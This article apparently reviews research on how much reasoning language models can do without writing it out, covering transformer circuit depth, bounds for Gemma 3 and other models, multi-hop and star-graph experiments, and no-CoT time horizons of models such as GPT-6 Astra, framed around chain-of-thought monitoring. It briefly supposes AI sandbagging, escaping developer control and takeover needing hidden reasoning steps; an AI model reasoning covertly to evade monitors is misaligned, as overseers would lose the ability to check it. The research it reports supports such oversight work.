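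It is also unclear whether today's models have a horizon of this kind. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues from everyday experience that models don't always seek reward on the episode, since a model that did would be far more annoying to use and would waste effort on strategies that work in training but obviously fail outside it. A commenter strongly disagrees, citing other users who find current models quite misaligned.

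Myopia is still useful as a principle for designing training, but it is no longer a good reason to trust a model. Developers can choose not to reward a model for sacrificing something now to gain more later, and MONA shows in small experiments that this can prevent some kinds of cheating. But neither this nor next-token pretraining guarantees that the model has no long-run goal. Ruling one out would require a way to check the objective inside the model, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* said in 2023 that it was not clear how to do this.

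## How many steps in a row can one forward pass perform in principle?

A model with a harmful long-run goal would have to work out how to pursue it. If that takes more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Researchers quantify this limit using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs.

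### Adding eight numbers in three rounds

Adding eight numbers two at a time takes seven additions in any order. One person needs seven steps, but four people can finish in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. The fewest rounds needed to add $n$ numbers is $\log_2 n$, rounded up, which is ten for a thousand numbers and twenty for a million.

A circuit is a diagram of such an arrangement. Each node, or gate, performs one simple operation, and wires carry the results to other gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The circuit for eight numbers has size 7 and depth 3. Depth measures the serial part of the work, because even with a separate processor for every gate, the computation takes as long as its longest path.

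Some problems are hard to rearrange in this way. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating with the remainder. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. If the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown, nobody has found a way to reach the thousandth result much faster than by working through the earlier ones.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

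In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. Each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least $k$ of them are 1, but the number of gates can grow only as a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$.

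One forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in a row because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This parallelism also lets developers train on every position of a text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, so developers may be giving up depth of computation for faster training.

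If some widely believed but unproven conjectures hold, problems outside the class include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a problem closer to scheming, that of planning a series of actions when each action changes the situation and chance affects the results. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much such planning in one pass.

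However, the theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, and it does not rule out a particular model solving the same problem for every input it will ever receive. For example, researchers widely believe that tracking five cups through a series of rearrangements lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. But any two consecutive rearrangements combine into one, so a network could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements would take ten rounds, and a list twice as long would take one more. If the conjecture is right, any fixed number of layers must fail once the list is long enough, but a model with several dozen layers might handle a very long list.

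The theorem also depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Early proofs assumed infinite precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal instead let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to number the tokens (17 bits for 128,000 of them). Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, or fewer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for fixed precision, called $\mathrm{AC}^0$, where gates cannot take a majority vote among their inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) still places transformers in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ at precision far beyond what is practical. An overview from August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that essentially all known results without chain of thought also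 place transformers in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

### What written reasoning adds

When the model writes a token and reads it back, the computation starts again from the bottom layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let $\text{CoT}(t)$ be the problems a transformer can solve by writing about $t$ tokens before its answer, and $\text{TIME}(t)$ the problems a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t$ steps. For an input of $n$ tokens,

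$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. The left half means that each written token can carry the computation forward by at least one step of the machine. What a model gains therefore depends on how many tokens it writes.

| Tokens written for an input of $n$ tokens | What the transformer can solve |
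|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | At least anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In this theory, a very short chain of thought adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of tokens would help. The limit on depth disappears when the chain of thought is long. Li and colleagues proved that a model with fixed-precision numbers and hidden states that grow slowly with the input can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, even if each gate depends on the one before it.

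They also trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, needed no written steps, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form, deciding whether a sum is odd or even. The other three tasks were the repeated squaring above, combining rearrangements, and evaluating a circuit from its description. On these, transformers without written steps either needed a great many layers or failed, while those with written steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

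The positive results are for somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how the network normalises its hidden states. They also let precision grow with the length of the text, including the written steps. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the changes to attention and normalisation. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still makes similar assumptions.

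### A number for a particular model

A statement about what happens as inputs grow without limit does not tell a developer how much a given model can compute before its next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure the depth of the actual network. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. For a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters, the depth is

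$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\substack{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size}\\ \text{polynomial in } S}}\;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

The definition uses the circuit whose longest path is shortest, among all circuits within the size limit that compute the same function as the network. The size limit excludes a gigantic table that lists the right output for every possible input.

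The opaque serial depth of a language model is the length of the longest stretch of computation between points that people can read, such as the input and the written tokens. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text the model accepts.

Finding the best circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

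| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

All the multiplications in a layer happen at once, so they add 1 to the depth. Adding four products takes two rounds. The first hidden layer needs no addition because it has only one input. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would add one round to each of the two sums, raising the depth from 9 to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it from 9 to 13.

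### The bounds for Gemma 3

The same method works for a real language model, although it takes longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. In these bounds, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
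| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

In the 27-billion-parameter model, 52 of the 62 layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Each has a depth of 185, however long the text is. The other ten attend to the whole text, and each has to compute two sums over all $T$ tokens. One adds up the attention scores so that the weights can total 1, and the other adds up the information that attention retrieves. Each sum takes $\log_2 T$ rounds, and the rest of the layer has a depth of 165. Looking up the input token, the final normalisation and the output scores add another 52. Together this gives

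$$52 \times 185 + 10 \times (165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, $\log_2 T$ is 17 after rounding up, so the length of the text accounts for 340 of the 11,662 steps. Doubling the length would add 20 steps, or less than 0.2%. A longer prompt gives the model more material to work on in parallel but almost no extra steps in a row.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers and hidden states of $D$ numbers, the general bound is

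$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

which means that the depth grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets. Twice as many layers double the bound. Twice as many tokens, or hidden states twice as long, only add a fixed amount per layer. A model can therefore become much larger without becoming much deeper. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The bound would rise far more if a model passed its hidden states from one pass to the next in place of readable tokens, because the depths of all the passes would then add up.

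### Do mixture-of-experts models have less depth?

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. A layer in such a model has many feed-forward "experts" instead of one feed-forward part, and each token goes through only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding layers, so the model might have fewer layers than a conventional one of similar size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested this with a program that calculates an upper bound on a model's depth from its code. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The program misses some shortcuts, so its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have less depth. But their mixture had 28 layers and was tested with a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and was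 tested with its full context. The difference in layers alone could explain more than half of the gap.

Three months later, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on two Gemma 4 models with a context of 256,000 tokens and got the opposite order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports a bound of 21,235 for a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a conventional model with 31 billion. Most of this reversal is probably an artefact. The mixture sorts tokens by expert and later restores their order so that it runs efficiently, and the program counts this sorting as depth although it contributes nothing to the result. The paper's general formula leaves out the sorting, which makes it the same for both kinds of model. So mixing experts does not itself make a pass much shallower or deeper, and any reduction in depth comes from using fewer layers.

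### Deciding what counts as readable

The bound also depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether what a model writes partway through a computation is readable. One is to test whether people or other models can use it to answer questions about the computation. The other is to ask what training optimised it for. Text should be readable if training made it imitate human writing and other incentives stayed weak. But the first method requires a trained model, and for the second, nobody has defined how much reinforcement learning is too much for the text to count as readable.

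Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule that avoids both problems. Their measure, developed at Redwood Research, is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code or images as well as prose.
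- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.

New tokens invented for private reasoning would fail the second condition. A system that translated its hidden states into paragraphs of ordinary words and back again would fail the third, because the words would only be a code. Training sends gradients back through hidden states, but it must not do so through the tokens, because they could gradually acquire meanings they don't have in human text.

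Ordinary reinforcement learning does not break these conditions, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. Developers can therefore calculate NLS depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training method and how they intend to run the model. But a model whose reasoning has become gibberish gets the same score as one that reasons in clear English. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend measuring readability separately.

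Their gates are also more powerful. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes one gate. Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues it takes a path of three. Since the model's activations have only 16 bits each, two of them also fit into one value. For a standard transformer with hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, this gives roughly

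$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and 32,768 tokens, the formula gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. A detailed count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954.

### Depth has grown slowly

Sheffield and colleagues calculated NLS depth for a range of open models and found that it mostly follows the number of layers. NLS depth grows with about the fourth root of a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, so a model with 16 times as many has only about twice the NLS depth. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that.

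They expect slow growth to continue as long as developers keep scaling the same kind of transformer. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If active parameters grow with its square root, as an influential study of efficient training recommends, and depth with the fourth root of active parameters, then each year multiplies depth by

$$5^{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4}} = 5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

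At that rate, depth doubles about every three and a half years. Developers have instead added serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought, which a monitor can read.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, which is less reassuring in this light. Sheffield and colleagues think the models OpenAI released just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, an increase that would otherwise take years. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

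Kimi-K3, a recent open model, can also perform unusually many steps in a row for its number of layers, because it uses a form of attention that updates a hidden summary of the text as it goes along. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the extra steps came from more layers.

### Elementary operations are not reasoning steps

The bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B works out at about 188 operations per layer. Most of these are rounds of addition inside a single sum or normalisation, and retrieving one fact may take several layers, so the bound is not the number of reasoning steps the model can take without writing. The bound for Gemma 3 1B fell from 4,490 to 1,954 when Sheffield and colleagues changed the rules for gates and found more shortcuts, so bounds calculated under different rules are not comparable.

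DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme case. Each of its 61 layers performs two normalisation procedures, each with a depth of about 100, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could not hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might give less weight to paths that involve little computation.

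The bounds are also only upper limits, and a model's true depth could be much lower if the same function has a shallower circuit that nobody has found. One model's bound may be lower than another's because someone analysed it more cleverly. This matters less for very large differences. A system that ran a thousand passes on hidden states alone would have about a thousand times the depth of one pass, however depth was counted.

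The bounds also don't predict what a model will learn. The theorems about chain of thought show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. For example, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge, without reasoning, whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. It did little better than chance, although a transformer trained on a problem of this kind needs only one layer. Qwen3-32B had far more depth than the task needs but had not learned to use it for counting. Better training could close such gaps without adding layers, so developers have to test a model to find out how much it can do without writing out its reasoning.

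## How many reasoning steps do models take unseen in practice?

The simplest test of hidden reasoning is a question that needs two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each step a hop. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with no chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method they had used on its rhymes to trace how it does this.

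In the trace, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The team then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the answer must have depended on which state the intermediate features represented.

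The trace also contained a shortcut alongside the two hops. A model that has often read "Dallas" and "Austin" in the same texts can get from one to the other without representing Texas, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it took both hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often appear together.

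### Why models in 2024 often missed the second hop

Models in 2024 often failed at two-hop questions even when they knew both facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence that models performed the first hop but only moderate evidence that they performed the second. Larger models were better only at the first hop.

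Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that models may fail because the result of the first hop arrives after the state has passed the layers that store the second fact. In open models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found that the first result usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer only in later ones. To test their explanation, they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue, which gave the model another chance to look up the second fact. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The criterion was lenient, since they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

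A late first hop can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught GPT-4o and three smaller models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact and combine the two in writing, but when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers then made Llama 3 8B store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in its upper layers, so that it could retrieve them in the right order, but the model still failed.

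The same models could combine facts that had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B also correctly answered about 20% of questions that linked an invented fact to a real one, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the creator of that language. It couldn't have memorised those answers, so it must have taken both hops. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer without learning to use its own hidden representation of Hay to look up something else. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn this skill with a lot of training.

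### A puzzle with no shortcuts

Factual questions are awkward to interpret because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has read together. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, avoided this with star graphs, the planning task that Bachmann and Nagarajan had found transformers unable to learn. All the information is in the prompt, and every puzzle is new. Here is a star graph with three branches of three nodes each:

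```
        17 --- 4 --- 29
       /
      8 --- 31 --- 12 --- 6
       \
        23 --- 9 --- 15
```

The model gets only a shuffled list of the links in the drawing, such as 12–6, 8–23, 4–29, 31–12, 8–17, 9–15, 8–31, 17–4 and 23–9. It also gets the start, 8, and the target, 15, and has to name the first node after 8 on the path to 15.

Nothing near the start helps. Nodes 17, 31 and 23 are all linked to 8, the three branches are equally long, and the numbers are random, so a model that looks only at these three links can do no better than guess. It can find the answer by tracing back from the target:

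| Step | Link the model has to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–15 | The target hangs from 9 |
| 2 | 23–9 | 9 hangs from 23 |
| 3 | 8–23 | 23 is next to the start, so it is the answer |

A model could also work forwards from 8, but it would have to follow all three branches at once to see which one reaches 15. Either way, it needs information from the far end of a branch before it can make the first move. The rest of the route is easy because each later node leads to only one new node, so the researchers ask only for the first move. They make the puzzle harder by lengthening the branches, and count each link between start and target as one step.

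### Ceilings at three, five and seven steps

Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. To compare the two cases, the researchers convert accuracy into a skill score. With $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

so a guesser scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With three branches, an accuracy of 80% gives a skill of 0.7. They tested each length with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passed at that length if its skill was clearly above zero for at least one of the five, by a margin that pure guessing would reach less than once in 100,000 tests.

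They trained the models separately at each length, on only the correct first node, and the models had to answer without any written reasoning. They could not train GPT-5.4 further, so they tested it only by prompting.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
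| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | None | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the small transformer. Size made a much bigger difference to the number of branches a model could handle. The small transformer could not handle ten branches even at three steps, while all the fine-tuned language models could. The total number of nodes was not the obstacle, because GPT-4o could solve a graph with ten branches of three nodes but not a much smaller one with two branches of six.

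The small transformer had eight layers. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also stopped at three steps, so the limit was not due to a lack of depth.

These ceilings are approximate. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on graphs with four or five branches but no better than chance on graphs with two, three or ten, so whether training succeeds may depend partly on luck. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples of each kind of graph, and might have managed more steps with more examples. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis acknowledge this possibility but doubt it, because the models drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the branches become one node longer, and more data didn't raise the ceiling for the open models.

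The five-step figure for GPT-5.4 without examples is probably too low. At six steps, its skill was positive for all five branch counts and averaged 0.19. With only 100 test puzzles each, none of these results passed the strict threshold on its own, but five positive results are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model can fail at six steps because it can't carry out that many in its hidden states, or because it never learns a method for doing so during training. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis call the second a discovery problem, and most of their evidence suggests it is the cause.

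The training loss doesn't reward partial progress. A network that has learned to trace back only two links of a five-link branch ends up at a node in the middle, which is wrong, and the loss doesn't reflect the two correct steps. The models first learned to name any node next to the start. They then either improved abruptly to near-perfect performance or, in the small transformer's case, memorised the training puzzles and kept guessing on new ones.

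Models can often use a strategy on longer puzzles than the ones they can discover it on. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o stayed at chance when trained on six-step puzzles, but both could solve six-step puzzles after training only on five-step ones. The abstract of *The Depth Ceiling* gives eight steps as the overall limit for such models, although the paper's account of GPT-4o implies above-chance results at nine.

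The problem almost disappeared when the researchers trained the models to write out the nodes as they traced back from the target. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates, and they were nearly perfect even at 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. The task is therefore easy for a model that knows the method and can write out its steps.

Saparov and colleagues (2025) had reached a very different result. According to Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, the small transformers in that study were trained on a mixture of easy and hard search problems, and they solved problems of at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single forward pass, without writing any steps. Such a mixture works as a curriculum, because the model can learn to trace back two or three links, be rewarded for that, and then extend the method one link at a time.

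The small transformer could also learn from written reasoning that the researchers gradually removed. They first had it write the whole trace, then dropped the first node from the required output, then the second, and so on, until only the answer was left. With two branches, it could then solve six steps in its hidden states, twice as many as it could discover without this help. With three or more branches, it could still solve only three steps.

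Execution has limits too. When a fine-tuned model failed on branches longer than those it had trained on, it often named a node on the correct branch that was too close to the target. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes. The model had apparently started tracing back in the right place but run out of steps.

The small transformer's attention patterns fit this account. In the puzzles it could solve with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between target and start, and moved from the target towards the start through successive layers. In puzzles it couldn't solve, its attention spread evenly over all the branches. The researchers did not intervene on these patterns, so the patterns show where the network's attention went but only suggest how it found the answer.

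Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see the ceiling as support for chain-of-thought monitoring. If models can't discover long strategies in their hidden states, they must either be taught those strategies or write the steps down. The strength of this support depends on whether ordinary training resembles the experiment, in which each model saw puzzles of only one length. Pretraining text contains easy and hard versions of many kinds of problem, which is closer to the curriculum that produced 15 steps. The researchers also note that real tasks often give stronger hints along the way than a star graph does. The experiment with disappearing steps also suggests that training a model to write less could move some of its reasoning into its hidden states, at least when it already knows the method.

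### GPT-6 Astra on questions with up to six hops

The strongest model in that study was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a researcher wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave them to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions told each model to answer in its first token without working anything out. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times and gave 540 answers in total. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

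One question begins with Albert Einstein and asks for a chemical element. The researcher also tried shorter versions that skip the early hops and name the place those hops lead to.

| Hop | From | To | Astra correct when the question starts here | Sol correct when the question starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Albert Einstein | Ulm, where he was born | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | Ulm | The Danube, the longest river there | 62% | 4% |
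| 3 | The Danube | Belgrade, the capital furthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| 4 | Belgrade | The inventor whose name its airport bears | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | The inventor | The number of letters in the surname | not tried | not tried |
| 6 | That number | The element with that atomic number | not tried | not tried |

With three hops left, Astra was always right. With five it was right 62% of the time, and with all six, 20%. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so this last drop probably comes from the length of the chain. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance, even with 50 answers each.

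Overall, the researcher estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one needs a somewhat rare fact, and that Sol can manage two or three. Astra does better with familiar facts. One question describes a flag, and the model has to identify the country, its national drink, the grain used to brew it, the first three letters of that grain's name, and a famous physicist whose first name starts with those letters. Astra was right every time and Sol 5% of the time. Neither model could decode a message from one worked example of the code.

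The researcher describes the test as unsystematic. It has no error bars and covers two models, and its questions have little to do with what people use the models for. The researcher made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training. Astra could still have reached some answers without taking every hop. The researcher thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions but has no way to check.

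A model could get the element question right by guessing. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed a number in that range would have a fair chance of naming the right element without identifying the surname. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because a model that made the same lucky guess every time would score 100%. The 540 answers per model are therefore strong evidence about 24 prompts, several of them variants of one another, and weaker evidence about questions of this kind in general. However, Sol's poor results on the same questions suggest that the answers weren't easy to guess.

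The researcher guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would take at most three hops, that sandbagging people couldn't detect would take more, and that escaping the developer's control or taking over would take a lot. Nobody has broken these tasks down into hops.

### Arithmetic without writing anything down

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post that followed up this test, replaced facts with arithmetic. Its benchmark, LatentMathBench, gives a model a few variables and a long list of operations and asks for one final value. A list might start like this, with $a = 8$, $b = 9$, $c = 2$ and $d = 3$:

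| Operation | New value |
|---|---|
| $b = b - d$ | 6 |
| $d = a + 1$ | 9 |
| $b = b - c$ | 4 |
| $c = d - b$ | 5 |

The post reports how many operations each model could do while being right half the time. Astra could do roughly four times as many as Sol, the next best of the OpenAI models tested, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

Some of that came from shortcuts, because on long lists with a single variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the operations. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some values much more often than others. To limit this, the test also included versions that only swap values, or that use only addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

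OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would not have led readers to expect this. If the statement is accurate, Astra uses a similar depth much better, perhaps partly through looping. According to the post, depth as OpenAI reports it is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it out.

### Why the step counts don't fit on one scale

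GPT-5.4 passed at seven steps and Astra at four or five hops, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 can reason further ahead. The tests count different things:

| Test | One step | Source of the information | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star graphs | Following one link | The prompt | Beating chance for at least one number of branches |
| Questions with several hops | Recalling a fact, counting letters or similar | Mostly the model's memory | Share of repeated answers that are right |
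| LatentMathBench | One operation on small numbers | The prompt | Right half the time |

Recalling a fact is probably a bigger step than following a link. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could first read the result of the first hop at around layer 27 of 80, on average. With eight layers, the small transformer followed three links, and six links after its training with disappearing steps. Following a link is also the same operation every time, whereas the element question requires geography, spelling and chemistry.

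A puzzle can also have more steps than a network has to take one after another. In the arithmetic example, the second operation doesn't depend on the first, so a network can do both at once, and the longest dependent chain has three operations. In a star graph, a network could in principle combine links in pairs, as with the cup rearrangements, and cover eight links in three rounds. The attention patterns suggest that the small transformer worked link by link, but nobody has checked whether GPT-5.4 does the same.

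Word order also matters, and a comment on the LatentMathBench post suggests it is why models manage far more operations than hops. The list of operations starts with the first calculation, so a model can work through the list as it reads. In the element question, Einstein comes last, so the model can't begin the chain until it has read nearly the whole question.

The pass marks also differ. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 was near-perfect on star graphs only up to four steps. Its average skill fell to 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so a stricter pass mark would have put its ceiling at four steps instead of seven.

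Human time isn't a common measure either. The researcher estimates that someone who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the hop questions Astra gets wrong. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which also found large gains on chained lookups, estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

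Comparing models on the same test avoids these problems, and Astra does much better than Sol on both hops and arithmetic. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis judged that the star-graph limit was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the most capable models of the time. They did not test Astra, and its results on other tests are a good reason to repeat the experiment with it.

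## How large a task can current models complete without writing any reasoning?

Counting hops works only for questions that break into clear steps. Researchers put chess puzzles, exam questions and computer code on one scale by using the time a person would need for each. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing without writing any reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person three minutes.

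*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) put GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon at about three minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra did so well on the same tasks that the team could no longer measure its horizon properly. Its horizon is probably several times as long as GPT-5.5's, but the figure depends heavily on assumptions.

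### From test scores to minutes

The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

The main estimate uses questions with single-token answers, so the model has to do all the work in its hidden states. Tasks with longer answers, such as writing a program, are a less clean test of what a model can do unseen, because it can work out later parts of the answer while it writes the earlier ones.

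For each question, the researchers needed the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks included these times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of human times.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, as the evaluation organisation METR had done for models that reason in writing. One way to write this curve is

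$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k}$$

where $p(t)$ is the success rate, corrected for guessing, on tasks that take a person time $t$. When $t = H$ the success rate is one half, so $H$ is the time horizon. The slope $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by $2^k$.

Human time is an imperfect measure of reasoning, partly because people also need time to read the question. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt. They gave o3-mini eight attempts at each question and dropped the questions it never solved. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens.

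### Doubling once a year

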